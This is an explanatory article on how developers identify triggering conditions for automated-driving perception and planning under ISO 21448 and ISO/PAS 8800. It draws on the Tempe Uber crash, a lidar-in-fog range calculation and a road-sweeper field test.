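# Finding triggering conditions for automated-driving perception and planning before release

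## What a triggering condition is and why it must be found before release

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario, such as low sun or an unusual road sign, that sets off hazardous behaviour in a vehicle with no faulty part. The term comes from ISO 21448, an international standard for driver assistance and automated driving, first published as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from a fault-free system's specified behaviour or technical limitations. The standard applies to emergency systems such as automatic braking and to driving automation from level 1, where a system shares control of the car with a driver, to level 5, where it drives everywhere without one. Developers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions before release and change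 the design where the vehicle's response is unacceptable.

### Dangerous with nothing broken

Automated driving is a loop of sensing, planning and acting. Sensing covers the cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and the software that turns their signals into a list of nearby objects. Planning picks a path and a speed, and acting means steering, braking and accelerating to follow them. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, describe such a system for motorway driving. Every 50 milliseconds their planner receives a map, the car's position and motion, the state of the road and weather, and a list of surrounding objects with each one's predicted movement over the next six seconds. It uses these to compute a trajectory, which a controller turns into commands for the steering, engine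 and brakes.

The software in this loop is either learned or hand-written. Learned perception, usually a neural network, detects and classifies objects using rules that a training process fits to labelled data. Hand-written logic is planning, tracking or fusion code whose rules engineers wrote and can read. Conrad and Schildbach's planner is hand-written, and it solves an optimisation problem whose constraints and vehicle model its designers set explicitly. They also assume in their analysis that the object list is complete. On the road, a neural network may have to produce that list, and it can leave out a pedestrian even when all the hardware is working.

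An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning behaviour, such as a radar losing power or a program departing from its design. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that this approach implicitly assumes that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. ISO 21448 exists because that assumption can fail. A radar can meet its data sheet and still not detect objects far enough away, and a program can follow a specification that omits a case. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate abuse of a function, cyberattacks and eye injuries from a lidar beam.

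### From the condition to the harm

ISO (2022) illustrates a triggering condition with a car on a highway whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The causal chain behind this event has several steps, and the terms for them recur in every search method.

A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness of one of two types. A specification insufficiency is an incomplete or wrong statement of what the system or one of its elements should do. ISO's examples include an incompletely specified following distance and an uncommon road sign that the specification omits. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier. When an insufficiency in one element of the system is activated, that element produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency.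 For example, the object list may contain a "vehicle" where there is only a sign. The wrong output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, which in this example is braking for no reason.

Hazardous behaviour does not always cause harm. A car that brakes unintentionally on an empty road slows down and drives on. With another car close behind, the same braking becomes a hazardous event, and it causes harm if the driver behind cannot stop in time. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through this case in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They explain that unintended braking needs further analysis because rear-end collisions are neither generally controllable nor harmless.

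In ISO's example, the insufficiency is in the braking system, whose perception is inaccurate or whose algorithm misclassifies. The triggering condition is in the scene, and ISO describes it as "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification of the road sign". A car passes thousands of signs without braking, so the presence of a sign cannot be the whole condition. Something else contributes, perhaps the sign's position on a bend or the light on its surface. The example doesn't specify what it is, and the search methods have to find it.

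The car behind is not part of the triggering condition, although there would be no collision without it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, make this distinction by sorting scenario conditions by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the step from behaviour to harm. An obstacle's colour can affect only a camera's image. Its presence affects both the image and whether a failure to brake ends in a crash. Road friction affects the crash but not the image. A triggering condition always affects the input, but many conditions that affect the input are not triggering conditions.

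Some harms require more than one triggering condition. ISO describes a highway assistant that steers under the driver's supervision, with a cabin camera to check that the driver is watching. One condition causes a sensing error that puts the car on an incorrect path. A second condition defeats the cabin camera, so the system does not detect that the driver has looked away. The crash requires both conditions and the inattentive driver. ISO treats the inattention as indirect misuse because it removes a safeguard but does not cause the incorrect path. Switching on a highway function in a city is direct misuse, which can itself be a triggering condition.

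The vocabulary of ISO 21448 is incomplete. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, note that the standard uses "hazardous behaviour" throughout but never defines it. They define it as a concrete action of the vehicle, visible from outside as motion, that brings about at least one hazard. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard also uses "hazardous event" in its diagrams without explicitly defining it, which leaves readers to choose between the diagrams and the older definition in ISO 26262. Czarnecki and Kuwajima find that the standard lacks concepts for sequences of errors, which are what matter with a neural network whose output changes from frame to frame. A detector that misses an obstacle in a single frame usually does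 no damage, because harder braking a moment later makes up for it, but a miss that persists during the approach can cause a crash.

ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can set off the reaction. Most conditions identified through analysis on paper are only potential, and confirming one requires a test.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The operational design domain (ODD) sets the limits of the search. It is the set of road, weather, traffic and speed conditions in which the developers intend the system to operate. In Conrad and Schildbach's example, the functions run on German motorways with a surface of asphalt or concrete slabs, at up to 130 km/h, between −20 and +50 °C, in winds below about 74 km/h, and with no pedestrians or bicycles. Their list does not limit fog or the height of the sun, so the search has to cover both. An ODD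 of this kind also does not show which of the permitted conditions will cause trouble.

Specifying an operational design domain (ODD) does not keep the vehicle inside it. Koopman and Widen argue that when no human is driving, the system itself must avoid leaving its ODD and must respond safely when an unforeseen event forces it out.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Two of the areas have their own clauses in the standard.

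| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: developers test these scenarios under Clause 10 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: developers estimate the remaining risk under Clause 11 | Area 4 |

Clause 7, which comes before both, has developers identify potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions. Each successful identification moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. Developers then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it is not, Clause 8 offers remedies such as a better sensor, a narrower ODD or a handover to the driver. Clause 10 then covers testing the known scenarios, both on the separate sensing, planning and actuation parts and on the integrated vehicle. Clause 11 addresses what the analysis missed, for example through long drives on public roads or by randomly varying scenario parameters. *Is Scenario Generation Ready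 for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that ISO suggests for evaluating this residual risk, and finds none for measuring the size of the set of hazardous scenarios.

A small area does not necessarily mean a small risk. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, while risk also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is. They also point out that developers who estimate risk have to combine the chance of meeting a triggering condition, *T*, with the chance of being in a scenario where the behaviour can cause harm, *E*. The two are generally not independent, so developers should use P(*T*) × P(*E* | *T*), because P(*T*) × P(*E*) can be badly wrong. For instance, heavy rain might both hide a vehicle from a camera and lengthen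 the stopping distance.

One reason to search for triggering conditions, rather than only drive a test fleet and count failures, is the distance the fleet would have to cover. For emergency braking, Betschinske and colleagues follow an example in the standard's annex, which requires that unintended braking be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If all vehicles in a country cover *M* kilometres a year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the benchmark is one event per *B* = *M*/*A* kilometres. They model unintended braking as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. A system exactly at the benchmark then has a probability of exp(−τ/*B*) of showing no event in τ kilometres. To reduce that probability to 5 per cent, a fleet has to drive about 3*B* kilometres without any unintended braking. If *B* were 10 million,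 the fleet would have to drive 30 million kilometres, and each further type of hazardous behaviour needs its own calculation. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that a distance derived in this way is not feasible for higher levels of automation, but they find no alternative that can fully replace road testing.

Even an affordable fleet test would give only a rate, which is not enough to identify the sign, bend or light that caused the braking. Without knowing the condition, developers have little idea what to change or which roads to exclude. After release, customers and other road users are exposed to the condition.

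Koopman and Widen doubt that the search for triggering conditions can be finished before release. They write that ISO 21448 allows for repeated experiment but presumes that developers can make specifications complete enough before deployment. The objection has force, but the standard does not depend on a full list of triggering conditions. Clause 11 calls for sufficient confidence that the risk from those still unknown meets the acceptance criteria, and Clause 13 adds monitoring in the field. How much confidence developers can justify depends largely on how well the earlier search worked.

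### Working backward and working forward

Graubohm and colleagues distinguish two directions of analysis in the standard. A deductive search begins with a hazard and works back to its causes. In the braking example, analysts would start from "the car brakes hard with nothing ahead" and ask which entry on the object list led to the command and what in the scene could have produced that entry. An inductive search begins with a suspected condition and works forward to its effects. Analysts might take a sign gantry just beyond the crest of a hill and ask what the radar would return, how the classifier would label it, and whether the car would brake.

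A search in either direction can miss whatever its starting list leaves out. Graubohm and colleagues examine the hazard of coming too close to a pedestrian and derive two hazardous behaviours from it: the car fails to stop, or it steers out of its lane towards the person. They warn that an analyst who forgot the steering case would also miss its causes. In an inductive search, analysts cannot examine a condition that nobody put on the list. One scenario can also have several possible triggers, and one trigger can lead to several hazardous events, so ISO emphasises that analysts should keep the connections traceable.

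Reasoning backward from a hazardous behaviour to its causes works best when engineers can read the system's rules. In hand-written logic, an engineer can read the branch that led to a bad decision and work out which inputs reach it, but a trained network has no such branch. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method starts from a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle and derives, module by module, the pattern of errors that would produce it, such as the total time for which an obstacle goes undetected during an approach. For a perception module, the method gives an upper limit on how often the pattern may occur. Developers then know how much error they can tolerate, but they still have to find the scenes that cause it.

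### Where the standard places learned perception

The contents list for Clause 7.3, which covers the analysis itself, has a general subclause followed by one on planning algorithms, one on sensors and actuators, and one on misuse. No heading mentions learned perception, which is neither a sensor nor a planner. The subject is still within the standard's scope. A table in the introduction assigns functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to this standard, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that went out for comment, has a section on machine learning in an annex of guidance. But analysts who work through Clause 7.3 by heading have to decide for themselves where the neural network belongs.

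*Risk Management Core* (2023) finds that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying specification insufficiencies. This gap is awkward for learned perception, where training data and labels partly serve as the specification. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with that problem.

ISO 21448 is being revised, but the 2022 edition remains the published standard. *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the revision to 14 October 2025. ISO's record for the next edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists it at stage 20.20, an early stage, with study of a working draft beginning on 3 July 2026. The revision could change the standard's vocabulary. So could changes to ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, from which ISO 21448 borrows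 its basic terms. ISO 26262 is also being revised, and a working draft of its vocabulary part dates from March 2026.

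## What a specification gap means when perception is learned from data

In hand-written logic, a specification gap is a missing or wrong rule that a reader can point to, such as a planner having no rule for a car that cuts in from the right. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, observe that machine-learning components approximate the target function from training data rather than from specific requirements. Much of the requirement on a detector is therefore in the images, the labels people gave them, and the score developers used to choose the final network.

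Learned perception has a specification gap when the vehicle can encounter an input for which neither the written requirements nor the training data and labels determine the correct output. An assessment of each search method should therefore separate what it finds in learned perception from what it finds only in hand-written logic.

### Classes, labels, conditions and metrics

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a camera-based stop sign detector for UK roads for the British standards body BSI. Engineers first set a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles for the whole vehicle, then use that number and the braking distance to derive requirements for the detector. It must detect stop signs on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and it must place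 each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A further requirement, on false detections, has an ordinary gap in its wording. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the detector should report no sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames, but it could also permit false detections in 98 per cent of them. A careful reader can find and reword that ambiguity, but the gaps in the data are harder to see.

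A specification gap can be a class that nobody defined. In one example, a sign detector's training data consists of about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes. Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife were rare, so the developers merged them into a single class to balance the dataset. As a result, the detector cannot report which animal a sign shows, and a planner that should slow down more for deer than for toads lacks the information to do so. The developers also removed German signs that do not apply in Britain, but the dataset still lacks British signs that do not appear on German roads.

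Labelling rules also leave cases open. Hawkins's rule is that the bounding box, the rectangle a labeller draws around a sign, must contain the entire sign even if something hides part of it. The rule determines the box for a sign half behind a branch, but not how much of a sign must be visible before it needs a label. The robustness requirement lists obscuration of 10 and 50 per cent and nothing higher, so one labeller could label a sign that is 90 per cent hidden and another could leave it unlabelled without either breaking the rule.

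In the example, too few images show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones from a generative model. Combinations of conditions are a larger problem. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Some of these are not viable, but the 52,000 images cover 43 classes, an average of only about 1,200 per class, which is fewer than the number of combinations. Hawkins describes the list as simplified, and it omits falling snow. If the images also lacked snow, neither the list nor the images would specify how the detector should perform in it.

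The metric acts as a requirement because it determines which network the developers accept. Hawkins uses mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and box accuracy into one score, and requires at least 0.90. The score measures box accuracy by how much the predicted and true boxes overlap in the image, but the safety requirement is in metres on the road. Hawkins therefore requires developers to calculate distances from the video and justify the threshold. Even then, an average can hide the errors that cause crashes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that missing a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while missing one far away may be harmless. A score that weights both misses equally can rise while the detector gets worse at short range.

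### A pedestrian in a costume

Suppose a person in an inflatable dinosaur suit crosses the street and the detector reports no pedestrian. One engineer calls this a performance insufficiency, because the requirement was to detect pedestrians and a person in a costume is a pedestrian. A colleague finds no costumed people in the training set, and no mention in the labelling guide of costumes or of the plastic dinosaur outside a toy shop. The colleague calls the failure a specification insufficiency, because nobody had decided whether such a shape counts as a person.

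Both views are reasonable. A human reader brings an understanding of the word "pedestrian" to the written requirement, while the network has only the labelled examples. The literature is also inconsistent about where to draw the line. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) write in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that biased training data and incomplete datasets can lead to performance insufficiencies. Sahu and Carlan class an input inside the operational design domain but outside the training distribution as a data defect. They also hold that the data take the place of requirements, so their view is closer to the colleague's.

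If the labelling guide says that costumed people count and the training set contains hundreds of them, a detector that still misses one has a performance insufficiency. If labellers had no rule and guessed, the insufficiency is one of specification. Between these is the case where a written rule covers costumes but the training images do not. Heavy rain in Hawkins's example is like this. The requirement names heavy rain, so the right output is settled, and the remedy for the remaining performance insufficiency is more data.

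The classification affects how to repair the problem. Adding pictures of costumed people before anyone has decided how to label them trains the network on the labellers' disagreements, and adding a rule to the labelling guide does not change the network until someone relabels the images and retrains it. The classification also affects how to search for problems, since a document review can find the missing rule but only a test on images can show that the detector misses the person.

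### Specifying perception in part

Salay and colleagues say that developers prefer machine learning for perception tasks because these tasks are difficult to specify. Engineers can still write a partial specification, which states some properties that the output must have and leaves the rest to be learned from data. For example, they can require that a pedestrian in plain view not disappear from the output for a single frame, or that no pedestrian be reported as four metres tall, without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

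Salay and colleagues, like Czarnecki and Kuwajima, specify the patterns of error that matter, and tie each pattern to a driving scenario. In one scenario, the car is waiting to turn left, and the pattern is a run of frames in which the detector misses or misplaces an oncoming vehicle, so that the car turns into its path. Patterns can also be quantitative. One example covers every drive in which at least 30 per cent of the frames contain a missed object within 20 metres. Salay and colleagues divide an overall limit on the probability of a crash due to misperception into limits for each pattern, and then into error rates that developers can measure on test data.

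This fixes the metric, but it assumes the right answer for each frame is already defined. Formally, a misperception is an input *x* whose output *y* differs from *T*(*x*), where *T* is the "ground truth" of how the task should be performed. Nobody has written down what *T*(*x*) is for the person in the dinosaur suit.

Another approach is to use human performance as the standard. Hawkins wants evidence that the detector is no worse at spotting stop signs in fog than a competent human driver. The developers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images until the detector falls below the required score, and the chosen network maintains a score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. For the comparison, they would also need the haze level at which a competent driver stops seeing the sign. This kind of requirement needs no definition of a stop sign, because the detector should recognise any sign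 that people can still recognise.

The objection is that terms such as "competent driver" and "recognise" cannot be fully specified. Someone has to decide which people to ask, how long they may look at each image, and what to do when they disagree, and the answers cover only the images those people saw. Koopman and Widen's concern that ISO 21448 presumes sufficiently complete specifications before deployment applies especially here.

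The objection refutes any claim that the specification is complete. It is weaker against using partial requirements in a search, because a search needs only a way to tell that a particular output is wrong. A panel of people can judge the output for a hazy stop sign even if none of them could define one. Partial requirements help least with classes that nobody thought of, because nobody will have collected images of them to show the panel.

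### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test vehicle with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the recorded data. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failure. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph, and then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

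| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
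| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The labels came from the perception stage, which could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, does not describe the classifier's training images or labels, so the reason is still unclear. A person walking beside a bicycle may not have fit either the pedestrian or the bicyclist class, or the training set may have contained few such people at night. Reading the system's design would not have revealed either problem.

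The system predicted paths using rules that the NTSB could describe in a few sentences. It gave each object a goal based on its label, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as static. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded the object's past positions. It also gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, although it could project a crossing path from their observed speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

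An engineer could have found the danger in these rules by reading them. The system restarts its prediction each time it relabels an object, so an object that is relabeled often enough can cross the road while the system keeps predicting that it will stay put or follow a lane.

The two NTSB documents differ on how the labels and the rules are related. The factual report states that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The final report says that the system could identify pedestrians but that its designers had not included jaywalking among the goals it could assign to them. This later account fits the published rules better. It also means that the failure had more than one cause. Even without a jaywalking goal, the system might have predicted a crossing path if it had steadily labeled her a pedestrian, and it might have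 detected her sideways movement under any label if it had kept her position history.

Uber changed both rules after the crash and replayed the sensor data through newer software. It reported that this software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The replay does not show which change mattered most, because the classification had improved along with the rules.

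Another rule applied in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the system suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. If the collision was unavoidable by then, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. Engineers had written the rule to compensate for detection errors, but it also prevented hard braking when the detection was correct. The operator, who was the main safeguard, had been watching a television show on her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

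Midblock crossings were a known scenario, but Uber had not built that knowledge into its prediction rules. Its fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing there, and their training covered jaywalkers.

The crash also shows a difficulty with requirements that refer to human ability. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react. Dashboard camera video made the road look dark, but investigators who visited at night found that the street lights lit the crossing point well enough. A panel that relied only on the video might have excused the system for missing a person whom a driver on the spot could have seen.

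### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements in production vehicles. It provides a model of how errors arise in these elements, a method for deriving their safety requirements, and a life cycle for datasets that includes a safety analysis of the data. The older standards still cover hazard analysis of the vehicle. ISO also states that the range of uses and the pace of change make it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk. Developers therefore have to argue for each project that the residual risk is low enough.

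According to Hawkins, the document requires developers to look for insufficiencies in the dataset, find their root causes, and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement on the AI system. Developers must therefore analyse the training set in its own right, which is not a separate topic in the headings of ISO 21448's Clause 7.3. They must also trace each refined safety requirement either to a requirement, assumption or critical scenario from outside the AI system, or to possible causes of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions.

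Developers must also tell the team responsible for the larger system if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them on only part of its input space. The input space includes both the road conditions and the technical properties of the incoming data, such as image resolution. For the stop-sign detector, developers might report that testing showed adequate performance only up to a haze level of 0.5. Designers of hand-written logic could then use this limit as a written condition, and the vehicle's engineers could exclude denser fog from the operational design domain or add a second source of information, such as a map of stop signs.

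A component may not get this scrutiny if nobody gives it a safety requirement. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that teams often exclude components that ISO 26262 rates "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. In their example, the perception in a hands-off driving function wrongly judges that the road is within the permitted domain, so the driver lets go of the wheel while manual steering is still necessary. The fault-based analysis gave a QM rating because the driver remains responsible for the car, but a SOTIF analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injury.

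ISO plans to replace the document with a series of full international standards. In October 2026 it registered projects for a part on vocabulary and for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will contain general requirements. Later parts will cover the details of machine learning.

The reporting duty depends on someone finding the part of the input space where the detector fails and describing it in terms other engineers can use. Fog can be described this way because it has a name and a scale. But a group of failing inputs, such as people walking beside bicycles at night, cannot go into the report until a search has found what those inputs have in common.

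## Deriving conditions from the physics of cameras, radar and lidar

Engineers use sensor-physics analysis to find conditions whose effects on a signal they can calculate, such as fog, which weakens light. They follow the signal from its source through the air to the target, on to the receiver, and into the software that processes it. At each step they ask what in the surroundings could weaken, distort or imitate it. Each answer, such as spray from a lorry or a mirror at a bend, is a potential triggering condition.

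Radar and lidar are active sensors that send out radio waves or laser light and measure what returns, so the signal crosses the air twice. A camera is passive and relies on light from the sun, street lamps and headlights, most of which the vehicle's developers do not control.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), an industry guideline, divides what reaches a sensor into the target signal *S*, which comes from the object the sensor should perceive; noise *N*, which is background disturbance; and the undesired signal *U*, which comes from something else in the scene. The system misses a target when *S* is too weak relative to *N* or *U*, and detects a false object when its software mistakes *U* for a target. The guideline also breaks conditions such as rain into separate physical effects, which for rain are those on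 the sensor signal and on tyre grip.

### What disturbs each sensor

A camera needs contrast between the target and its background. Fog, rain and snow reduce contrast by scattering other light into the image. A low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate part of the picture, and an exposure that suits a sunlit road can leave a person in the shade almost black. A pedestrian whose coat matches the wall behind has little contrast even in good light. A drop of water on the windscreen distorts the image by bending the light, and nearby objects blur when the car turns. Many LED traffic lights flicker too fast for people to notice, and a short exposure between two flashes shows the light as off. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association also lists things that a camera system can mistake for real objects or markings, such as the shadow of a guardrail on the road and reflections in the shiny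 side of a tanker.

Automotive radar works at wavelengths of a few millimetres, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so fog barely affects it. The association rates the impact of fog as small for radar and great for lidar. Unwanted echoes are a bigger problem for radar. The association gives its top rating to metal road joints, manhole covers, bridges, tunnels and overhead signs, which return strong echoes where there is no obstacle. A radar that measures height poorly may place an overhead sign in the lane, especially where the road dips or climbs. This could be the detail missing from ISO's example of a car that brakes for a road sign.

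Radar waves can also reach a vehicle ahead both directly and by reflecting off the road. At some distances the waves from the two paths partly cancel, and the vehicle's echo fades even though nothing blocks it. A strong echo can hide a weak one, so the radar may miss a motorcycle riding beside a truck.

Lidar loses light in fog, rain, snow and dust, and raindrops and snowflakes also return echoes. A dark target returns little light, while a mirror-like surface sends the beam in another direction. Puddles and the convex mirrors at bends can therefore make an object appear where there is none. Mud, ice or water on the sensor's cover blocks or bends the beam. A scanning lidar measures its points one after another, so the scene can change during a scan. If a scan takes a tenth of a second and an oncoming car is closing at 30 m/s, the gap shrinks by three metres during the scan.

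### A lidar in fog

For a target large enough to fill the laser beam, the power *P* that returns to a lidar from distance *R* follows

*P* ∝ *ρ* exp(−2*aR*) / *R*²

where *ρ* is the target's reflectivity and *a* is the attenuation, roughly the fraction of the light that the air removes per metre. The exponent contains a 2 because the light crosses the air twice. The 1/*R*² comes from the light spreading out on its way back. The outgoing beam adds no such loss, since all of it lands on the target.

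Suppose that in clear air, where *a* is nearly zero, the lidar can just detect a target at 200 metres. The weakest return it can detect is then proportional to *ρ*/200². In fog, the return falls to this level at the distance *R* where exp(−2*aR*)/*R*² = 1/200². Taking square roots gives *R* exp(*aR*) = 200. With *a* = 0.01 per metre, *R* is about 85 metres, so fog that removes 1 per cent of the light per metre cuts the range by more than half.

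A target with a quarter of the reflectivity has half the range in clear air. The table gives the range for both targets. Its visibility column uses the distance at which a beam of light has fallen to 5 per cent of its original strength, about 3/*a*, and assumes that fog attenuates the laser and visible light equally.

| Attenuation per metre | Visibility | Range, first target | Range, darker target |
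|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 200 m | 100 m |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 113 m | 70 m |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 85 m | 57 m |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 48 m | 35 m |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 31 m | 24 m |

To turn these numbers into a triggering condition, analysts need to know how far ahead the vehicle must detect an obstacle. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5.3 m/s² needs 15 + 85 = 100 metres to stop. The lidar's range for the first target falls to 100 metres when *a* = ln(200/100)/100, or about 0.007 per metre, which is a visibility of about 430 metres. "Visibility below 430 metres at 108 km/h" is therefore a candidate condition with a threshold that testers can measure. The darker target leaves no margin even in clear air, so with any fog the lidar detects it too late for the car to stop.

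The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association takes the outer limit of such a condition from laws or weather statistics. One of its examples is the closure of roads when visibility drops below 50 metres. At that visibility, the lidar in this calculation would detect the first target at only 31 metres, so the vehicle could encounter fog much denser than the threshold on a road that is still open.

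The calculation covers only the weakening of the signal. It leaves out that a thin target fills only part of the beam and so fades faster with distance, that real fog is patchy, and that fog reflects some light back to the sensor. The 200-metre figure also assumes a fixed limit on usable power, but a neural network generally needs a group of points to recognise an object, and the number depends on its training. Testers can begin their measurements near 430 metres, but only a statistical test of the detector itself can show where misses become too frequent.

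### Listing the causes systematically

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association sets out a matrix for each sensor to prevent analysts from overlooking causes, such as considering fog but forgetting a mirror at a bend. The rows list causes, grouped by whether they lie in the vehicle and its sensor, in the surroundings or in the target. The columns list the physical or processing effects through which a cause can act, and each mark shows whether the effect is small, medium or great.

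The matrix also reduces the number of tests. The association treats causes marked in the same column as interchangeable because they act through the same mechanism. For example, if fog and blowing sand both attenuate a lidar beam, a test in sufficiently dense fog can cover both. Testers choose a cause that they can reproduce and whose range is at least as severe as anything in the ODD. They then judge whether the whole vehicle, including its sensor fusion, avoids collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would.

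Using one test to cover conditions that remove the same amount of light is reasonable for the sensor signal but riskier for learned perception. Fog and sand that remove the same amount of light still differ in colour and texture, and a network may have trained on many images of fog and none of sand. Passing the fog test would then give little assurance about how the network performs in sand.

BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the British publication of ISO 34502, also gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate automated driving. It applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse. The Japanese guideline has included general roads since 2023, and its 2026 version adds scenarios with pedestrians.

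An ontology, a structured list of concepts and the relations between them, can serve a similar purpose. *A Safety Analysis and Verification Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2021) proposed four steps: specify the system, analyse what influences it, identify triggering events and test them. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) made the analysis more formal. It describes every condition by its source, the stage of perception it affects, and its effect.

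The sources fall into objects the vehicle must perceive, things it should ignore (such as leaves), and changes to the whole environment (such as rain or darkness). They can combine in four ways: one can hide another, cover or light its surface, be carried by it, or resemble it. For instance, a wet road that reflects the sun combines a road surface with rain and sunlight. Analysts then take each property of a source, assume its worst plausible value, and rate the effect on each stage. For a movable obstacle of very low reflectivity, Xing and colleagues gave the strongest negative rating to the intensity of the lidar return and the weakest to the number of returns. Finally, analysts rank the conditions by likelihood and criticality.

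### A road sweeper on a campus

Xing and colleagues applied the ontology to an automated road sweeper with one front camera and two lidars. The camera recognised pedestrians and cyclists, the lidars detected kerbs and other obstacles, and no software fused the two. From seven sources, including pedestrians, rain and litter, the team derived 87 conditions. They tested 20 of these on a campus road, and 15 changed the sweeper's behaviour:

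| Result | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 | Water drops on the lidar; a thin rod sticking out from the roadside |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 | Low sun behind a pedestrian; a pedestrian squatting or on a skateboard |
| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 | Water drops on the camera; an umbrella hiding the pedestrian's head |
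| Unintended behaviour without a hazard | 2 | A picture of a person on a billboard; a pile of rubbish |

All nine tested conditions that acted on the classification of an otherwise good signal had an effect, compared with six of the eleven that acted on the signal itself. For example, the sweeper failed to recognise a squatting pedestrian in daylight, although the camera received plenty of light. Leaves covering the lidar caused no trouble, and neither did a carton of low-reflectivity material, although that kind of obstacle had received the strongest rating on paper. Twenty hand-picked conditions on one slow vehicle cannot give general rates, and both near collisions came from conditions that acted on the lidar's signal. Even so, the test is good evidence that a detector can fail well within the physical limits of its sensor.

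Xing and colleagues found those nine conditions before the test by asking how a target's visible features might vary or disappear, rather than by deriving them from physics. They call a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical. The conditions they find this way depend on which features people expect a network to use. An analyst can easily think of an umbrella that hides a head, but a network might rely on a background texture that nobody would think to list.

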